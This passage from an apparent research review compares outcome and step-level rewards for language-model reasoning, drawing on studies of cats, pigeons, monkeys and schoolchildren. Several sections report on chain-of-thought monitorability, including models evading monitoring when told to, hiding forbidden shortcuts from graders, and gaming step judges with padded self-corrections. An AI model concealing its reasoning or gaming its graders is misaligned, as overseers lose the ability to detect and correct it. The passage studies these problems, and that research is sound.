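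Swapping only a small share of the traces made the models worse, and accuracy recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that draws on these experiments, warns against reading such traces as a record of thought.

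These models had never learned what words mean, so the results may not apply to pretrained language models, which have read a great deal of text in which each line of an argument bears on the next. Valmeekam and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, in the same ways, with largely consistent results. But fine-tuning on irrelevant text teaches a model to ignore what the text means, so these results don't show that a model that has learned from relevant text ignores the meaning of its reasoning.

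### Sound computation that nobody wrote down

A model that finds a path through 99.5% of new mazes can't be guessing. The network must take account of the walls in some way that the trace doesn't describe. Perhaps the extra tokens help because the network runs once for each token it writes, and later runs can use the internal results of earlier ones. If so, writing the trace would help produce the answer regardless of what the trace means.

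A method the model doesn't write down may still be sound. AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent write nothing, yet researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero and working plans in the Sokoban agent. Yu and colleagues describe their model as learning shortcuts when it handled grids of numbers without spelling out the steps. If a shortcut is a method that fails on other cases, the low causal importance of the written steps can't establish that the model learned one. It may have learned to rotate a grid correctly in one go, as a pupil learns to halve 16 without writing anything.

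New types of maze are a better test. After reward training, the model that had learned from swapped traces of mazes without loops solved 99.3% of mazes from another loop-free generator and 81.9% from a third, which makes long corridors. It solved only 14.4% and 0.4% on two types that can contain loops, so its hidden method was not a general way of finding a path. The model trained on correct traces had learned to write out a search method that works on any maze, but it solved none of the mazes with loops, so writing valid steps on familiar mazes did not guarantee a method that works on new types.

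Hidden computation also has limits. Writing gave Qwen2.5-3B an 18-point advantage on the tasks where its reasoning scored well, so it could not do everything internally. These limits depend on the model and the task, so a small model may need written steps for the same kind of question that a larger one can answer without them.

### How readable the reasoning of frontier models is

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, 2026). Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths. The system card attributes the decrease to the reasoning containing less incriminating information when the model misbehaves (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026). Like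 a hint experiment, this evaluation tests whether the text reveals what the model is really doing. It doesn't measure whether the steps are valid or how often Astra relies on them in ordinary work.

OpenAI also tested how often models could change the way they wrote their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026). A model with this much control over its wording could write different reasoning and still reach the same answer, so the wording is weaker evidence of how it got there.

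OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* notes that these findings rest largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. But the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

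Reward training is only one of the things that affect whether a model's written steps produce its answer. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reward training and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues call this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

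Astra reportedly uses one such design, a *looped* network, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Those steps could still be sound, but to find out, researchers would have to look for them inside the network, as they did with AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent.

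## Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

An outcome reward gives a lucky solution as much credit as a sound one, so an obvious remedy is to reward the steps too. One method rewards true claims in chess analyses, and another rewards reasoning that changes the answer. Most process rewards are simpler, with a person or an automated grader judging whether each step is right.

### Who or what marks a step

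Uesato and colleagues gave human annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained wrong information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. All the steps before it counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers threw out about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

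Cheaper methods derive the step labels from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, then scores the step by how often the final answers are correct. This measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether it is valid. If a model strikes out the sixes in 16/64, the step is invalid, but nearly every continuation will end in the correct answer, 1/4, so the step will get nearly full marks.

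A language model can also judge the steps, usually against a list of criteria, or a program can check them if they are in a form it can read. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a learned judge only predicts whether a step is right, while a program checks it.

### One problem, two verdicts

Suppose a model makes two attempts at simplifying 26/65:

- Attempt A notes that both numbers contain a 6, strikes out the sixes, and answers 2/5.
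- Attempt B writes 26 as 2 × 13 and 65 as 5 × 13, then cancels the 13s but answers 5/2.

Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first mistake as wrong, so Attempt A's steps score 1, 0 and 0 even though its answer is right. Attempt B reaches the wrong answer, but its steps score 1, 1 and 0.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe a common way of combining the two kinds of reward:

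reward = λ × average step score + (1 − λ) × answer score

Here λ is the weight on the steps, and the answer score is 1 or 0.

| Weight on the steps (λ) | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Attempt B scores higher than attempt A once λ exceeds 0.75. But this method still gives each attempt a single reward. If GRPO compared only these two attempts with λ at 0.9, every token in attempt B would get an advantage of +1, including those in the upside-down fraction at the end. So a reward can be based on steps and still give every step in a solution the same credit.

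Liu and colleagues use the judge only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers. Tokens before the error get a partial reward, and the rest get nothing. In attempt B, training would discourage the upside-down fraction without discouraging the factoring. But they don't check solutions with right answers for errors, so their method would still reward attempt A for striking out the sixes.

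Failed attempts often contain useful steps. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, Liu and colleagues found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and that this correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. They also took AIME questions that a model had failed 32 times and had it continue 32 times from each correct opening. The model solved 8 of the contest's 30 questions this way. But it got up to 1,024 more attempts at each question, so it might have solved some of them without the openings.

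### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion weights. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers then chose either the most common answer or one selected with the help of a learned judge. The outcome-trained judge learned from whether final answers were right, and the step-trained judge from the human step labels.

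| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the answer | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward from an outcome-trained judge | Outcome-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
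| Imitation, then reward from a step-trained judge | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the best-known result. The two models answered about equally well, but the one rewarded for answers made more mistakes in its steps. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and correctly answered 12.

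Two details weaken this as evidence for process *reward*. The process-based model in the second row learned by imitating written solutions and received no reward for its steps. The annotators also often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% rate would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

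Surprisingly, the judge trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In Weisstein's four fractions, striking out digits does give the right answer, so a judge trained on them would presumably learn to approve that step.

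*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used human step labels on a larger scale. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a judge trained on these labels improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on final answers. This shows that step labels make better judges. But the judge only chose among solutions that a model had already written, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model trains against such a judge and can learn its weaknesses.

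### Counting the misplaced rewards

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a single score for the final answer rewards wrong steps and penalises right ones. They took about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems and had a language model judge each step. Half of the 388 solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. In total, 350 of the 1,928 steps in these solutions were wrong (18.2%), and training would have rewarded them. In solutions with the wrong answer, 1,622 of the 3,252 steps were right (49.9%), and training would have penalised them.

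The 49.9% figure depends on how steps are counted. The judge was told to assume that all previous steps were correct, so a step that reasoned properly from an earlier mistake could count as right, though Uesato and colleagues' rule would count it as wrong. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues found that only 34% of a failed solution came before the first error.

Xie and colleagues then trained models with separate scores for each step. For every problem, GPT-5 compared correct and flawed solutions and wrote a short list of recommended steps, common mistakes and clever ideas. During training, a smaller language model decided which items on the list applied to an attempt, and to which step. Each step's score was then compared with the scores for the same step number in other attempts at the problem:

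advantage of a token = advantage from the answer + relative score of its step

So a mistake in the third step lowers the credit for that step alone. The comparison is crude, because the third step of one solution may serve the same purpose as the fifth step of another. But when Xie and colleagues removed the comparison, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%, and the model began to write its whole solution as a single step.

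Qwen3-8B averaged 53.4% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 69.0% when the same lists were used to score each solution as a whole, and 72.5% when they were used to score each step. Scoring individual steps therefore seems to help, although the difference is much smaller than the total gain from training.

The evidence about the quality of the steps is weaker because it comes from one attempt at each of 30 AIME problems. The model trained with step scores got 85.2% of its steps right, compared with 80.8% for the model trained with one score. All 14 of the step-scored model's right answers had no wrong steps, compared with 10 of the other model's 12. Two flawed solutions are too few to establish a difference, and the untrained model's four right answers also had no wrong steps.

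### Step reward without an answer reward

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* tested a reward that left out the final answer and scored only the steps, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on GSM8K. A program compared each step with the calculations in a reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

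| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, even when the individual calculations looked plausible. Rewarding both the steps and the answer gave almost as many right answers, and the reasoning was valid far more often. According to the paper's abstract, the steps-only model produced more valid steps, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.

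The last two columns come from only 45 questions, and each model was trained once. Strangely, the steps-only model matched the reference least often, even though its reward measured that match. Another mixture, with 10% of the weight on steps, reached just 49.3% accuracy, below the model rewarded only for answers. So the experiment illustrates how locally correct steps can fail to form an argument, but it doesn't reliably show which mixture is best.

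### Whether outcome reward can do as well in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs only moderately more data than learning from step rewards. Intuitively, total rewards can reveal the value of individual steps. Suppose an agent chooses A or B and then C or D, and the total rewards are 1.0 for AC, 0.6 for AD, 0.7 for BC and 0.3 for BD. Even without scores for the individual choices, we can infer that A is worth 0.3 more than B, and C 0.4 more than D.

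The theorem concerns attempts that someone has already collected. It estimates step rewards from the totals, then limits the error in predicting how well a new policy would do. Leaving out constant factors, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of collected attempts, M is the number of possible reward functions under consideration, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the collected attempts did. If the new policy takes a step in 50% of attempts and the data contain it in only 5%, C is at least 10, and the same accuracy needs at least ten times as much data as when C is 1.

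C compares single steps rather than whole sequences. If a policy takes each of ten independent steps twice as often as it appears in the data, the ratio for each step is 2, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Researchers had thought that outcome rewards would require the larger ratio.

This advantage mostly disappears for language models. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so different attempts provide information about the same situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two attempts that begin differently never reach the same situation later. Jia and colleagues note, when discussing a related training method, that coverage of single steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. The theorem therefore guarantees much less for language models, but it doesn't make outcome reward look worse, because learning from step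 rewards normally needs good coverage too.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that has to find good attempts itself. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, with two options at each, and only one sequence works. An agent that learns only whether the whole sequence worked may need about a million tries. If it learns after each step whether it is still on the right path, about 40 tries are enough. Liu and colleagues prove a gap of this kind for their own method. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that the gap can be exponential even in a two-step problem, if the rewards have a complicated enough form. They also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many other problems, so these gaps are worst cases.

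Jia and colleagues also found a flaw in rewarding each step with the chance of success after it, as measured by sampled continuations. Suppose one route has a 50% chance after its first step and 100% after its second, while another has 80% after both. The first route ends with a better chance, but its rewards add up to 1.5, less than the second's 1.6. Rewarding the *change* in the chance of success avoids this, because the changes along any route add up to the final chance minus the starting chance.

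The theorem's most important limit for the question of valid steps is its assumption that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. Under this assumption, a step is good if it contributes to the outcome. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 would therefore count as a good step, although a teacher who read the working could see at once that it is invalid.

### When the result is the steps

For a proof, rewarding the answer can be the same as rewarding valid steps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) uses the example of proving that A implies (B implies A). In a formal proof, one assumes A, then assumes B, and repeats A, which the first assumption allows. This shows that B implies A, and dropping the first assumption gives the full statement. A proof checker such as Lean can provide the reward as a single yes or no, and it will never accept a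 proof with an invalid step.

Such a reward still has the credit problem, because a proof with one bad line out of a hundred earns nothing. A proof can also earn the reward while including a true lemma that nothing else depends on. And most mathematics is written in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. *LeanPRM* partly gets around this by using step labels from Lean to train a judge that reads only ordinary language. The labels are exact, but the judge can still make mistakes.

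Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to check proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it listed. The researchers therefore used a second checker to judge whether those faults were real, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the result.

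The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model that writes a fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model gains much more by fixing a flawed proof than by admitting the flaws. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws.

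The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own checker. But the model used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, checking each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds. Still, the result is strong evidence that a learned judge can be good enough to teach valid steps, at least when experts supply the first labels and other checks catch flaws the judge reports that aren't there.

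### Learning to please the marker

Step rewards depend on judges, and judges are often wrong. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the judge and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether an item applied, but only 81% of the time on which step it belonged to. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* cites evidence that step judges usually do badly on problems harder than those in the standard datasets. Human judges have limits too, and Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can reward a computer chip's layout for using little power, but only an expert can mark the steps of designing one. A judge who rewards only familiar steps may also discourage a better method that nobody has seen before.

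Random mistakes in the labels slow training, but a policy can learn to exploit consistent ones, as *VeriGate* warns. Xie and colleagues report a likely example, in which their lists gave credit for visible effort such as checking a result. After training with one score per solution, the model averaged 25.4 self-correcting phrases per response, up from 0.9 before training, and 48.1% of its responses looped. With step scores, these figures were 14.8 phrases and 26.5%. The lists can't explain all of the looping, because 56.8% of the untrained model's responses also looped by the same criteria. They may not explain all of the extra phrases either, because reward for answers alone made DeepSeek-R1-Zero write "wait" far more often.

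Even a judge that never mistakes an invalid step for a valid one can't tell whether the model used the step to reach its answer. Suppose a model recognises an answer from memory. In one attempt it writes that it remembers the answer, and in another it writes a correct derivation that had no effect on the answer. Both attempts earn the same reward for the answer, but the derivation earns more for its steps. Training will then make the model write more derivations and fewer admissions, without changing how it gets the answer. Similarly, if a judge penalises reasoning that mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

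Developers who want to use written reasoning to find out what a model is doing therefore have a good reason to hide it from graders during training. But invalid steps behind right answers then go uncorrected. Hiding the reasoning also gives up an advantage that step rewards have for some kinds of behaviour. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each action separately, the assistant would get no reward for changing what users later want.

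When the steps are themselves the product, as in a proof, the developer can compromise by grading the finished proof strictly and leaving the reasoning that came before it ungraded. But the same network writes both, so habits it learns to get better grades on its proofs could still spread to the ungraded reasoning.

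## Animals and pupils rewarded without understanding

Animals don't write down their steps, so experimenters can only watch what a rewarded animal does, how quickly it improves, and how it copes when the situation changes. Pupils can also explain their answers, so an interviewer can compare their marks with their reasons.

### Cats in boxes

In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) describes experiments from 1898 in which he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and left food outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as pulling a wire loop or turning a wooden button. Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they happened to open the door. Over many trials, the useless movements gradually disappeared.

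In 24 trials in a box with a loop, one cat's escape time fell from 160 seconds to 7. Averaging its times in groups of six trials smooths out the lucky and unlucky ones:

| Trials | Average time to escape |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 64 seconds |
| 7–12 | 20 seconds |
| 13–18 | 10 seconds |
| 19–24 | 7 seconds |

Thorndike took this gradual improvement as evidence against reasoning. A cat that had worked out what the loop did would pull it at once from then on, so its escape times would drop suddenly and stay low. Two other cats escaped several times from a box with a thumb latch but later failed to, which Thorndike thought would be impossible if they had understood the latch.

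The argument is stronger about how the cats learned than about what they could have learned. In one box, the string from the loop to the bolt ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so even a cat that could reason had very little information for working out how the box opened. Thorndike also accepted that a cat might learn a very simple act from a single success without reasoning.

Thorndike built another box with no mechanism, and opened it whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, and soon began licking as soon as he put them in. Licking and pulling a loop worked equally well as ways to escape, although only the loop was physically connected to the door. Over time, however, the licking shrank to a turn of the head and a flick of the tongue. If Thorndike didn't open the door after one of these feeble licks, the cat didn't lick again at once, whereas it would have pressed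 again on a latch that failed to open. The cats seemed to treat the two acts differently even though both earned the same reward, and he couldn't explain why.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

In Thorndike's boxes, the cat's act at least caused its release. In Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), a clock presented food to hungry, caged pigeons at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight birds developed clear rituals. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

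Skinner argued that the bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit further. This is a pure case of the problem of uniform credit, because nothing the bird did caused the food to arrive.

A simple model shows how chance can produce strong habits. Suppose a pigeon has five possible actions and starts with one ticket for each. It draws a ticket at random to decide what to do, and puts it back. Whenever food arrives, it gains another ticket for whatever it was doing. Over many birds, each action averages 20% of the time, because the food favours none of them. But each bird ends up with a favourite, which in the long run takes up an average of

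(1/5) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 46%

of its time. So the birds should develop strong habits, but different ones.

Some of Skinner's results fit this well. After he stopped the food, one bird made its hopping step over 10,000 more times before it nearly stopped. He later extinguished the hop again and restarted the timed feeding, and the bird began walking about the cage instead. If the hop had been a natural response to regular feeding, it should have come back.

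Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Their birds did various things early in the interval, but as the next feeding approached, most pecked at or near the wall with the food hopper. Pecking also took over in birds that had usually been doing something else when the food came. Accidental reward can't easily explain this, because it should have strengthened the other behaviour.

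According to Timberlake and Lucas (1985), Skinner explained the rituals by accidental pairings of behaviour and reward, while Staddon and Simmelhag explained them by *stimulus substitution*, in which an animal responds to a signal for food much as it would to the food itself. Timberlake and Lucas preferred a third explanation, that the rituals come from the species' normal ways of looking for food. When the hopper was in the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled as if foraging on the ground.

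Skinner maintained his position in a later passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, saying that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of each bird's ritual was unpredictable. Both sides agree that pigeons do things that have no effect on when the food comes, but they disagree about whether the ritual arises by chance or the bird's feeding habits largely determine it in advance.

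### Trained animals that drifted

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows, museums and advertisements, and by 1961 had worked with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) supported reward training in general but described a series of failures that it could not explain.

In one display, pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. They learned quickly and at first ran back and forth eagerly. Over weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them, and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it earned too little food to get through the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the behaviour worse.

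The Brelands trained a raccoon to pick up one coin and drop it into a box, which it did with some reluctance. When they required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box, as raccoons do with crayfish. Chickens that had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide started dragging them into the cage and hammering them on the floor. At least 20% of the chickens trained for that display failed for this reason.

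The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. A trained act that resembles the animal's way of getting food gives way to the instinctive behaviour, even when this delays or prevents the reward. The pigs worked harder and earned less, which is almost the opposite of taking a shortcut. The drift also contradicts the simple view that any behaviour will die out if the animal knows a more rewarding one and is free to do it.

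The paper doesn't show how common such failures are. The Brelands chose their examples from the cases that went wrong, and most of their animals presumably performed well enough to be profitable. In an interview in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland Bailey recalls that biologists and many psychologists welcomed the paper, while some behaviour analysts, including Skinner at first, thought the couple were abandoning the field. The Brelands had kept using rewards, but they objected to the assumption that an animal arrives as a blank slate, equally ready to learn any response to any signal.

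### Monkeys that learned how to learn

Thorndike's cats improved gradually on one box at a time. Harry Harlow asked in 1949 what would happen if an animal earned rewards on hundreds of different problems. A monkey saw two objects, one with food under it. The food stayed under the same object for several trials while the objects changed places, and then Harlow introduced a new pair.

The monkey can only guess on the first trial with a new pair, but the result is all it needs to choose correctly afterwards. If there was food under the object it chose, it should choose that object again, and otherwise it should switch. Psychologists call this "win-stay, lose-shift". Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that Harlow's monkeys were right on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, close to guessing. In the last 112 of the 344 problems,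 they were right more than 90% of the time.

Harlow called this ability a *learning set*. It can't be a preference for particular objects, since each new pair was unfamiliar. The same monkeys learned slowly on the early problems and almost at once on the later ones, so animals learning from reward aren't always limited to gradual improvement.

Later experiments suggest that variety helps when it stops a fixed preference from working. In one that Medin describes, 2,000 trials on six pairs gave monkeys no advantage when they moved on to new pairs. In another, monkeys that had learned ten preliminary problems practised with only four objects, but in every combination, so each object was correct in half of its problems. These monkeys did very well on new pairs straight away. A monkey can succeed on six fixed pairs by learning to prefer six objects, but no lasting preference works when the correct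 object keeps changing, so the monkey has to use the result of the latest trial. Moving the coin in CoinRun had a similar effect, because it stopped a fixed habit from earning the reward.

Medin also points out that, with practice, monkeys came to do better after a wrong first choice than after a rewarded one. Thorndike's account predicts the opposite, because it holds that a reward simply strengthens the act before it. The monkeys seemed to be using the result as information about where the food was. Part of the effect may come from a liking for new objects, which would also make a monkey switch after an error.

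Medin doubts that learning sets require abstract thought. In his theory, the monkey learns to expect a reward from an object, and what it learns about these expectations carries over from one problem to the next. So a monkey may use a strategy that works on any pair of objects without grasping the rule.

Rats provide a clearer case of learning something other than the intended rule. In *Learning to Learn*, Thomas (2019) describes an experiment he and Bailey ran to test whether rats could learn to choose the odd one out. The rats smelled three ping-pong balls, two with the same scent and one with a different scent. Food was always available under the odd ball, and the experimenters also put food in the other wells so that the rats couldn't find the right ball by smelling the food.

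On the second trial of each problem from the 16th to the 60th, the three rats averaged 81% correct. But on the first trial with new scents, they did no better than chance. A rat that had learned to look for the odd ball would have been right on the first trial too. The rats had apparently learned to try a ball and then stay with it or switch, which was enough to earn most of the rewards. An experimenter who looked only at the overall score could easily have concluded that they had learned the concept of oddness.

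### Benny and the answer key

Pupils can describe their rules, as twelve-year-old Benny did to the mathematics educator Stanley Erlwanger, who reported the case in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). Since second grade, Benny had learned mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and took a test on each skill. They needed at least 80% to move on. Benny had completed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils.

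To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point. 2/10 became 1.2, 5/10 became 1.5, and 400/400 became 8.00. He knew that 4/11 and 11/4 both came out as 1.5, and this didn't bother him. Of the 81 fractions whose top and bottom numbers are each from 1 to 9, his rule gives the right answer for only two, 5/5 and 9/6.

To add decimals, Benny added the digits as whole numbers and gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total. This made 0.3 + 0.4 equal to 0.07. The same rule for placing the decimal point is correct for multiplication, where he rightly found that 8 × 0.4 is 3.2 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.024. Multiplication exercises would therefore reward a rule that he also wrongly used for addition.

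It seems strange that a programme with so many tests didn't expose such rules, but several features of the marking protected them:

- The key had only one answer to each question. If it said 1/2 and Benny wrote 2/4, an aide marked him wrong. He concluded, correctly, that the key rejected some right answers, and then assumed that his other rejected answers were right as well.
- When he scored below 80%, he studied the pattern of the accepted answers and changed his own to fit.
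- Many exercises began with a worked example and could be done by copying its form. Turning 6 24/100 into 6.24, for example, takes no more than writing the digits in order with a point after the 6.
- The aide returned the work directly to Benny, so his teacher saw it only if he asked her about it.

Benny's belief that one answer could take many forms also kept him from seeing contradictions between his rules. He thought that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0 and that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and considered these the same answer written differently. He told Erlwanger that there were about a hundred kinds of rules for fractions, that someone very clever had invented them, and that finding the accepted answers was "like a wild goose chase". Marking an answer wrong can lead a pupil to correct a rule only if the pupil takes the mark as evidence against the rule.

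Erlwanger worked with Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. By then, Benny could turn 29/10 into 2.9 and 8/100 into 0.08, but he still thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. When he added 3/10 and 4/10 as fractions, he got 0.7, and he saw no conflict between the two answers because the fraction problem had no decimals in it.

Measurement troubled him more. Benny was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm. He knew their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30 cm. He seemed determined to find out why, presumably because these were real heights and he couldn't dismiss the mismatch as a quirk of the answer key.

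Benny is only one pupil, so his case can't show how many others had similar rules. Leatham (2014) notes that he was the original subject of what became six case studies in Erlwanger's dissertation. His case also doesn't isolate the effect of marking only answers, because he worked alone and seldom discussed mathematics with anyone. But it does show that a capable pupil can pass years of tests while holding rules that a few minutes of conversation would reveal.

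### Teaching the reasons

In *Meaningful vs. Mechanical Learning* (1949), William Brownell and Harold Moser tested whether explaining the steps helps. They studied about 1,400 third-grade pupils learning two-digit subtraction, some of whom were taught the reasons for the steps while comparable pupils were not. They also compared two methods. To find 52 − 27 by borrowing, a pupil rewrites 52 as 40 + 12, then takes 7 from 12 and 20 from 40 to get 25. With equal additions, the pupil adds ten to both numbers, treating 52 as 50 + 12 and 27 as 30 + 7, then takes 7 from 12 and 30 from 50, which also gives 25.

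For each subtraction method, some classes learned only the steps, and others also learned why the steps work. Pupils who learned borrowing with the reasons did best overall, and they had a clear advantage on kinds of subtraction they hadn't been taught. The reasons helped less with equal additions, probably because it is hard to explain to an eight-year-old why adding ten to both numbers leaves the difference unchanged. When teachers gave no reasons, pupils who learned equal additions did well compared with those who learned borrowing.

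So the value of an explanation depended on whether the pupils could follow it. The mechanical classes also had much more than reward to learn from, because their teachers showed them every step. Unlike Benny's programme, this study tested the effect of adding explanation to demonstration.

### Paying for scores and paying for books

A reward can be given for a result or for the actions that are supposed to produce it. The economist Roland Fryer tested both with money in randomized trials in more than 200 city schools, reported in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011). In New York, he paid fourth- and seventh-graders for their scores on tests during the year. In Chicago, he paid ninth-graders for their grades. In Dallas, he paid second-graders $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it.

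Fryer found no statistically significant average effect on achievement in any of the three cities. The only significant effect was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas, who had been paid for reading. He warned that the trials were too small to rule out gains large enough to justify the cost.

Interviews in New York suggest one reason paying pupils for test scores did so little. When researchers asked pupils how they could earn more on the next test, they talked about reading the questions more carefully, slowing down and checking their answers. None of them mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher about something they didn't understand. They wanted the money but didn't know, or didn't think of, how to earn more of it, so they didn't try better ways of studying that the reward could have strengthened.

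The comparison between cities is weak evidence that paying for actions works better. The pupils in Dallas were much younger than those in New York and Chicago, the sums were different, and Fryer didn't randomly assign pupils to one kind of payment or the other. Paying for books also assumes that the adults have chosen a useful action. Pupils who passed the quiz without reading the book would still earn the $2.

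### Why rewarded behaviour often stays where it was taught

In *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer reviewed attempts to change behaviour in schools, clinics and institutions, looking at what happens to rewarded behaviour outside the lesson. They found that the most common approach was to reward the behaviour in one setting and see whether it appeared elsewhere, which they called "train and hope". This sometimes worked, but they argued that trainers should also teach the carry-over itself.

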